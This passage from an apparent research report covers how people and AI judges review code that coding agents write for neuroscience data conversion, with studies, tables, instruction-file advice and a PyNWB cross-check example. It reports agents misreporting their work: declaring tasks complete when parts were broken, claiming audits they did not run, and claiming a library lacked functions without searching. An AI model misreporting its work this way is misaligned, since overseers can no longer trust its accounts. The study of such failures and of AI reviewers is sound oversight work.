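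### How much agent-written code people read

In the survey, 52% of developers said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with it. Ma and colleagues have the same worry about duplicated functions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes studies of public repositories, which suggest that many of the changes agents propose receive no human review. When people are involved, they often guide the agent instead of independently inspecting its code.

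In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 2% of developers said that reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in agents' code that looked plausible. The h5py fragment without its offset is an example of such code.

Believing that AI wrote a piece of code may make people spend longer on it without reading it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the original code before AI coding tools became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Only some participants saw the label on any given passage, so any difference in how they reviewed it came from the label rather than the code.

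Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The largest increase, about 15 seconds or 60%, was for a complex 25-line passage. Short eye jumps between stops are a sign of close reading, and the label made no difference to their length, though many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't count how many each person found, so the extra time may have helped in a way that eye movements don't show.

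In *(Im)Paired Programming*, participants who reviewed the agent's edits file by file understood the finished program better than those who accepted edits automatically. Careful people may understand more to begin with, so this comparison can't show how much the reviewing helped. Even the file-by-file reviewers understood less on average than participants who had worked with a chatbot instead of an agent.

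Reviewers also seem to ask fewer questions about agents' code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) classified human reviewers' comments and found that 31% of those on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something, compared with 17% on agent-written code. Perhaps reviewers see less point in asking when the author is a program whose session has ended. Such questions are valuable when reviewing a data loader, because asking why the script drops a third of the neurons may uncover a serious mistake.

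None of this research studied scientists checking how an agent had processed their data. They might do better than software developers because they know the experiment, or worse because many have had less practice reading code.

### What an agent's notes are worth

A reviewer without time to read the code may read the agent's explanation of it instead. In the neuroscience benchmark, all agents given the main prompt had to keep a file of notes from their first action onwards, recording their decisions, their reasons and the results of their checks. They were also asked to report on every check "to help convince the user that the conversion code works". An agent that follows this instruction is writing partly to persuade, so reviewers have reason to treat its report with some caution.

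Such explanations can mislead reviewers. In one of the benchmark runs that swapped the mouse's left and right choices, the agent had written a comment giving the wrong meaning of −1, and its code followed the comment exactly. A reviewer who compared the two would have found no discrepancy. To catch this mistake, a reviewer needs a source that the agent didn't write, such as the consortium's documentation.

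All six agents wrote code that treated each of the Allen Institute's files as a session, even though their notes correctly distinguished files from sessions. A reviewer who read only the notes would have concluded that the agents understood the data. The notes could help a reviewer find the mistake, but only if the reviewer compared them with the script.

Zhang and Branson later added a sentence to the prompt telling agents that their code must implement their decisions as described. They also had their AI judges grade whether the code matched the decision separately from whether the decision was right; a script can pass either test and fail the other.

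Agents' statements about their progress also need checking. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often found that an agent had declared a task complete when parts were missing or broken. The harness's log is better evidence than the agent's notes because the harness records commands and their output automatically. If the notes describe a check against the original files but the log doesn't show one, the reviewer knows not to rely on the claimed check.

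Notes are still useful because they make assumptions visible. The script with the swapped choices computed the labels as `(choice_raw + 1) / 2`, and it takes a moment to work out what that does to left and right. But anyone who knows the consortium's convention would see at once that the comment above that line was wrong.

### What AI judges catch

Zhang and Branson also tested *agent judges*, AI agents that grade another agent's work. The two judges were Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, the same combinations that had done the original conversions. The judges received the script, notes and full log of each of 48 runs, and graded the same 1,236 decisions as the human evaluators.

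Each judge assessed the agent's work under two conditions. In the first, it could compare the work only with the published paper, the paper's code and the task description. In the second, it also had the experts' reference solution and a document explaining every decision in that solution. The first condition is closer to ordinary use, because a laboratory that already had an expert's solution would have little need for the agent's.

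To score the judges, Zhang and Branson treated the first human evaluator's grades as the truth. By that standard, 159 of the 1,236 decisions were mistakes, meaning that the evaluator had graded them as incorrect or concerning. Three measures describe how well a judge found them:

recall = mistakes flagged / all mistakes

precision = mistakes flagged / all decisions flagged

balanced accuracy = (recall + share of acceptable decisions that the judge accepted) / 2

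Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because most decisions were acceptable. A judge that approved everything would be right 87% of the time but catch no mistakes. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on unacceptable and acceptable decisions, would be (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

As an example, Codex without the reference solution flagged 323 decisions, of which 89 were mistakes. Its recall was 89 / 159 = 0.56 and its precision 89 / 323 = 0.28. It accepted 843 of the 1,077 acceptable decisions, or 0.78, so its balanced accuracy was (0.56 + 0.78) / 2 = 0.67. The full results were:

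| Reviewer | Mistakes caught, of 159 | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, no reference | 45 | 87 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Codex, no reference | 89 | 234 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Claude, with reference | 114 | 219 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Codex, with reference | 137 | 332 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Second human evaluator, with reference | 95 | 59 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

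Without the reference solution, Claude missed nearly three quarters of the mistakes and Codex missed 44%. Zhang and Branson conclude that judges without the solution were not much use even as an aid to a human reviewer. That may be slightly harsh, because a decision that Codex flagged was about twice as likely to be a mistake as one picked at random (28% against 13%). Its flags would therefore help someone who had time to check only a quarter of the decisions. Skipping the unflagged decisions would still be unsafe, because they included 70 mistakes.

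With the reference solution, the judges matched the second human evaluator's balanced accuracy, but they caught more of the mistakes and raised roughly four to six times as many false alarms, often because a decision differed superficially from the reference. A person using Codex's results would have to check 469 flagged decisions to find 137 mistakes. That is still much less work than checking all 1,236 decisions, but an expert who has studied the paper, its code and its data first has to write the reference solution.

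Both human evaluators had the reference solution, a summary of each decision, and the code that carried it out. The second human's result of 0.77 therefore measures how far two well-informed people agreed about what counts as a mistake. Nobody measured how many mistakes a scientist would find in an agent's script without that help, so the table can't show that people are better than AI judges at ordinary review.

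People who use AI reviewers often choose a model from a different company, hoping that it won't share the first model's blind spots. It made no consistent difference here. Without a reference, Codex was the better judge of both agents' work, including its own. With one, each agent's work got a slightly or clearly more accurate review from the judge in its own family. The balanced accuracies were:

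| Work by | Claude, no reference | Codex, no reference | Claude, with reference | Codex, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Codex | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Requiring both judges to agree before flagging a decision didn't solve the false-alarm problem either. With the reference solution, the pair caught 107 mistakes and raised 191 false alarms, so nearly two thirds of their joint flags were wrong.

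### Whether agents can take over the review

Better models could make much of this obsolete. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can already serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people, and that having people review AI-written code is a dead end. It argues that human reviewers are poorly placed to catch the deeper errors in such code and can't work faster as agents produce more of it. The survey and the eye-tracking experiment lend some support to these claims about human reviewers. Whether agents can replace them depends on AI reviewers being able to catch the errors that people miss.

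Newer models still let many faulty changes through. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a Python library for building websites. Every change had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a further check showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. Each reviewed every change at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

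| Model | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Reviewers raised false alarms in only 27 of 315 reviews of correct changes. A review by Opus cost about nine cents on average, so a laboratory could easily afford one for every script, though approval would not show that the script was correct. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a harness that uses AI reviewers in this way, so they had no obvious reason to understate the reviewers' performance.

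The figures may understate how well the models catch mistakes. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the task description may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked, and a reviewer can't be expected to enforce a rule it hasn't seen. When Shen and colleagues left those changes out, they could no longer show that high effort caught more mistakes than low effort.

That difficulty matters more for scientific data than for websites, because many of the rules are conventions that the files don't explain. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this on a very small scale by planting one bug in each of five functions. AI reviewers' success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how clearly the code revealed the rule that the bug broke. A panel of four models from three families produced the same range, so adding reviewers didn't help with a rule that none of them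 could infer from the code.

Swapped left and right choices are close to the hard end of that range, since `(choice_raw + 1) / 2` doesn't look odd. An AI reviewer could still catch the mistake by looking up the convention in the source code of `ibllib`, the official library that the script bypassed. Codex did this during its own conversions.

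## How to get agents to use official libraries, and when to let them bypass one

A reviewer has less to check if the agent uses the official library, and the simplest way to get it to do so is to ask. When Zhang and Branson required the library, agents nearly always complied, but the agents' results did not measurably improve. Requiring the library therefore makes code easier to review and maintain, but a laboratory needs other measures to get more accurate data.

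### Ask for the library, then check the script

A useful instruction specifies the library, the tools the agent must not use in its place, and what to do if the library fails. Firm wording matters more than a reminder to read the documentation. Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna four prompts, and the one that only suggested reading the documentation first scored about the same as the mildest (36.5, against 37.0). The next prompt required Luna to use the highest-level function that fitted the task and to write by hand only what it had confirmed the library lacked, which raised the score to 44.3. The strictest prompt reached 45.5, 23% above the mildest. The programs became simpler but no more correct.

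Reasoning effort had a larger effect. These are Luna's results with the strictest prompt:

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 27.8 | 38.9 | 45.5 |
| Tests passed | 51.4% | 69.6% | 84.5% |
| Library files read | 2.0 | 5.7 | 14.8 |
| Attempts that went back to the library after starting to write | 22% | 30% | 47% |
| Cost per problem | $0.023 | $0.055 | $0.149 |

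Luna's score rose by 63% from low to high effort, mainly because it passed more tests, and its cost rose more than sixfold. This result covers only one model, on problems whose instructions contained everything it needed. More effort can help an agent find a convention only if someone has documented it.

The strictest prompt required a final audit of hand-written code, but Luna often didn't carry it out. After the first run without errors, it mentioned an audit in 56% of attempts but opened the library again in only 40%. An agent's statement that it has checked its own code is therefore weak evidence, and an automatic check is better. Zhang and Branson's program, which searched each script for required and forbidden calls, is easy to copy. A laboratory could run a similar program whenever a script changes and reject any script that fails.

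A text search of the script can flag permitted code, such as using h5py to open a remote file and pass it to PyNWB, and it can miss a custom loader in another file that the script imports. A runtime check that stops the program if anything except PyNWB opens a recording with h5py would catch that loader.

### Instruction files

Most harnesses let users put standing instructions in a text file, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent receives at the start of every session. Barba recommends sorting the rules into things the agent should always do, ask about first, or never do. For a project with NWB data, the file might contain:

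```
Always: load .nwb files with PyNWB.
Ask first: before writing your own code for anything PyNWB does.
Never: change or delete files in data/raw.
```

Agents follow some rules in such files much more reliably than others. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 621 versions of instruction files from 268 real projects, along with 6,541 changes agents made under them. They turned 62.9% of the instructions into scripts that check changes automatically. Average compliance was 59.8%, but few rules were near that average, because agents followed some consistently and others almost never.

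A laboratory therefore can't assume that agents will follow its library rule about 60% of the time. It has to check whether they follow that particular rule, which is easy for a rule about PyNWB because the script shows whether the agent used it.

Agents did better in a controlled experiment by Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026). *Evaluating AGENTS.md* reports that they followed the instructions well and, in Voria and colleagues' summary, used tools named in the file far more often than tools it didn't name. But the files did not significantly improve task success, and they raised costs by about 20%. Requiring official libraries had a similar effect in the neuroscience benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, lists the experiment under null or conflicting results, alongside Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026). The guide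 advises measuring the files' effect and maintaining them like any other configuration.

A rule can also fail because the agent never receives it. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven systems and found that they load instruction files differently. Some stop at the first file name they find, so a rule in `CLAUDE.md` may have no effect if there is also an `AGENTS.md`. OpenCode loads an instruction file from a subfolder only when the agent uses the harness's reading tool on something in that folder. An agent that opens recordings from a Python script doesn't use that tool and might never see a rule stored next to the data, so the rule belongs in the project's top folder.

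### Libraries that are easier for agents to use

Developers can also make a library more attractive to use. Orlanski and colleagues tested a design method in which GPT-6 Astra first sketched 10 to 15 programs that users would want to write, each three to eight lines long, and then designed the library's functions to make those sketches work. It gave the task behind each sketch to a fresh agent that had only the library and its introductory page. If that agent wrote a longer program than the sketch, guessed a function's name wrong or had to look something up, Astra was supposed to change the library and try again. The finished sketches became runnable examples.

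This method raised the average score of the agents that used the libraries by 2.3 points. Their programs were shorter but no more correct, and each library cost $8.24 to design instead of $4.51. Orlanski and colleagues tested only the whole method, so it is unclear whether the examples, the trials or the sketches raised the score.

The trials seem the easiest part for a data library's maintainers to adopt. They could ask several agents to load a session without mentioning the library, then read the logs to see which agents never looked for it and where others gave up on it. They shouldn't copy the whole method, because Astra's instructions said that people did not need to understand the library at all, and scientists have to review what a data library does to their recordings.

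### What to publish with a dataset

Many laboratories publish data without maintaining a library. Zhang and Branson most strongly advise them to include working code that loads, processes and analyses the data, because an agent can run it to see how the laboratory meant the data to be used. They also recommend clear variable names, or at least a written description of each variable. For example, the field `R`, which agents misread as the mouse's actual choice, could have been called `instructed_right`.

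Their third recommendation is to release the processed variables that most users will need, so that users don't each have to rebuild them. This removes steps in which agents make different choices, but every user also inherits any mistakes in the processing. The fourth is to publish expected statistics, such as the number of sessions, trials and neurons, for agents to compare with their own.

Zhang and Branson saw the errors behind these recommendations but did not test whether following them helps. A standard format was not enough, since agents did not clearly do better on datasets stored in NWB or accessed through a consortium's library. Expected statistics help only if the agent checks its results against them. In early runs, agents often didn't check whether their number of trials matched the paper, so Zhang and Branson had to require this in the main prompt. An agent with a target number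 might also adjust its filters until it reaches that number with the wrong trials. Publishing the trial identifiers as well would expose this.

### Systems that restrict the agent

A stronger measure is to restrict the agent to approved processing steps. In *EasyBCI Agent*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a system for preparing brain recordings. A planning agent receives only a text summary of the recording and proposes a sequence of steps from a fixed list, such as `bandpass:4,38`, which keeps frequencies from 4 to 38 hertz. An expert confirms or changes the plan. A second agent writes the code for each step, and an automatic check rejects code that breaks the rules, for example by reading or writing files without permission. The system blocks changes to the original recordings. It calls the expert back if three repairs of a step fail, and the final code runs without the agent.

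The agent can't invent a new kind of step, but it still writes the code for the approved ones, so a reviewer must read new code.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on EEG, which records brain activity from the scalp. One person's recordings, or at most a few people's, would be a small basis for any conclusion, and this dataset had just two sessions of 40 trials each. The same simple classifier then tried to tell which of two actions, or which of four objects, the participant was imagining. Its accuracy was:

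| Processing | Two actions | Four objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 23.8% |
| Fixed pipeline by a doctoral researcher | 55.3% | 25.3% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 64.0% | 32.5% |
| EasyBCI, Opus 4.8 | 66.9% | 44.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 35.5% |
| EasyBCI, GPT-5.5 | 65.4% | 40.7% |

With 80 trials, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the differences of two or three points on the two actions mean little. The results for the four objects are more encouraging. The choice of model mattered much more than the restrictions did. Across eight models, EasyBCI's accuracy on the two actions ranged from 49% to 78%. Classifier accuracy is also an imperfect measure of correct processing. In the neuroscience benchmark, the run with the worst neuron selection had the most accurate decoder.

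*SciDataCopilot* (Rao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four agents that find the data, plan the processing, carry it out and combine the results. The planning agent retrieves and adapts workflows that succeeded before. On recordings of brain activity, the system matched human experts' results while working three to five times as fast, and it prepared weather data more than 30 times as fast as people working with spreadsheets. These comparisons with manual work don't show whether the system makes fewer mistakes than an ordinary coding agent.

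A laboratory can also let agents write new code and then collect the repeated parts in a library. In *Super Library Agent*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a series of related programs while maintaining one library for all of them. After each new program, the system summarises every block of code in plain language, uses the summaries to find blocks that do the same job, moves them into the library and changes the older programs to call it.

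For sets of eight websites, this reduced the total code by 9% and verbosity (the share of wasteful or duplicated lines) by 38%, while the sites worked about as well as before. When Sung and colleagues then requested one change across several sites, the agent had to add 256 lines instead of 936. Code that reproduces AI research papers, which is closer to scientific data processing, shrank by 5%, and its verbosity fell by only 2%. With a simpler version of the system, more of the websites' complexity ended up in overgrown functions than with no library at all.

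Such a library would let a laboratory fix a fault in its home-made loaders in one place, which is the main advantage of an official library. But as Sung and colleagues warn, one faulty edit also reaches every program that uses the library, so a person should review each change.

### Loading one session by both routes

If an agent has written its own loader, the most direct test is to load the same session with the official library and compare the results. Suppose an NWB file contains a voltage recording named `probe` and a column named `choice`, in which the documentation says that 1 means left. The check might look like this:

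```python
from numpy.testing import assert_allclose as same
from pynwb import read_nwb
from agent_loader import load

mine = load("session.nwb")
nwb = read_nwb("session.nwb")
probe = nwb.acquisition["probe"]

same(len(mine.trials), len(nwb.trials))
same(len(mine.spikes), len(nwb.units))
same(mine.spikes[10], nwb.units.get_unit_spike_times(10))
same(mine.volts, probe.get_data_in_units(), atol=1e-12)
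same(mine.times, probe.get_timestamps())
same(mine.went_left, nwb.trials["choice"][:] == 1)
```

Each `same` line stops the program if the two sides differ in length or by more than a tiny rounding error. The agent shouldn't continue until someone has explained the mismatch, since either route could be wrong.

The first two lines compare the numbers of trials and neurons. They catch dropped or duplicated records, but not a loader that gives each neuron its neighbour's spikes, so the third line compares the spikes themselves. A real check would compare spikes for every neuron.

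Checking the voltages requires comparing values rather than shapes or charts. If a loader omits the offset, its curve has the same shape as PyNWB's and a correlation of exactly 1 with it, so a correlation check would pass.

The check compares every timestamp because timestamps that are correct at the start of a recording can drift by the end. If the equipment took 30,000.5 measurements a second but the loader uses 30,000, the times are off by 60 milliseconds after an hour, which is enough to move a spike into the wrong 50-millisecond window.

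The last line catches swapped left and right labels, but only because someone looked up what 1 means. If the agent bases this line on the same wrong assumption as its loader, the check passes even though the labels are swapped. A person should write the check, or at least confirm that line against the documentation, and store the check where the agent can't edit it.

Checking only one session can also miss a fault that affects few of them. If a fault affects 5% of sessions, checking one at random has a 5% chance of revealing it, and it takes 59 sessions to reach a 95% chance. It is better to check every session, or to deliberately include unusual ones, such as a session with a nonzero offset or a missing stretch of data. The list of converted sessions should also be compared with the full list in the dataset. In one of Zhang and Branson's NWB datasets, two of three Claude Code runs converted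 only 144 of 173 sessions, and all 144 could have passed the check even though 29 were missing.

The check can't find mistakes that both routes share. If the file contains the wrong conversion factor, both return the same wrong voltages. It may also miss a wrong selection of neurons. Claude Code's three datasets from the International Brain Laboratory contained 6.7 to 8.2 times as many neurons as the reference. If the official library returns every candidate neuron and leaves the selection to the user, the two counts agree. Expected statistics published with the data would reveal the excess.

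Zhang and Branson sorted most of the agents' errors into five groups: unjustified filtering, wrong time resolution, faulty multi-step processing, unchecked assumptions about the data, and misread variable names. Much of the faulty work happens after the data is loaded, where PyNWB often provides no result to check against. That may be why requiring the official libraries made so little difference to the results.

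### When a bypass is reasonable

A bypass is defensible if the library is broken or lacks a function that the task needs. The agent should have to show this, because Luna often claimed that a library lacked something without searching for it. A short script that reproduces the error is good evidence of a fault, and the library's maintainers can use it too. For a missing function, the agent can list what it searched for and which version it searched. The bypass should cover only the affected step. An agent that can't get voltages through PyNWB can still load the trials with it.

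Another good reason to bypass a library is to check it independently. The agent should then write its loader from the format's specification and the original paper, not from the library's source code. The library's output can remain the main result unless the comparison shows a fault in it.

Bypassing the official library needs the least justification during exploration. Listing a file's contents with h5py, or drawing a rough chart to see whether a dataset is worth using, does no harm if the code stays out of the final analysis. The danger is that exploratory code usually works, so nobody replaces it. One rule to prevent this is that any number or dataset that leaves the laboratory must come from a script that uses the official library or has passed the cross-check.

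Speed is a weaker reason to bypass a library, but it can be enough if the official library is too slow to use and the faster loader passes the check on every session. No technical advantage justifies bypassing a library that enforces privacy rules or access limits. Only the data provider can grant exceptions to those rules and limits.

### What to record

Anyone who accepts a bypass should write down why, because the code alone doesn't show whether the choice was deliberate. Barba recommends a file of decisions, each with its context, the decision, the alternatives considered and the consequences. An entry for an invented case might read:

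> **2026-12-04: Read spike times with h5py instead of PyNWB**
>
> **Context:** Reading the spikes of all 173 sessions through PyNWB, one neuron at a time, takes six hours, and we repeat it every night.
>
> **Decision:** `load_spikes.py` reads the full list and its index with h5py. PyNWB still loads everything else.
>
> **Alternatives considered:** We considered converting the data once and storing a copy, but rejected this because the files still change every week.
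>
> **Consequences:** We will run the cross-check on all sessions after every change to the loader, the data or PyNWB. We will go back to PyNWB if its reading time falls below one hour.

The entry should also list the versions of the data and software, the result of the latest cross-check, and the name of the person who approved the bypass. That person should watch the official library's release notes for corrections and warnings that affect the loader. If the results are published, the methods section should mention the loader and link to its code.

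When an agent bypasses an official library, its failed attempts are useful evidence, although Barba thinks the full transcript of a session is not worth keeping because much of it may be dead ends. A failed call to the library shows that the agent tried it, and the next person can use the error message to work out what to test when a new version comes out.
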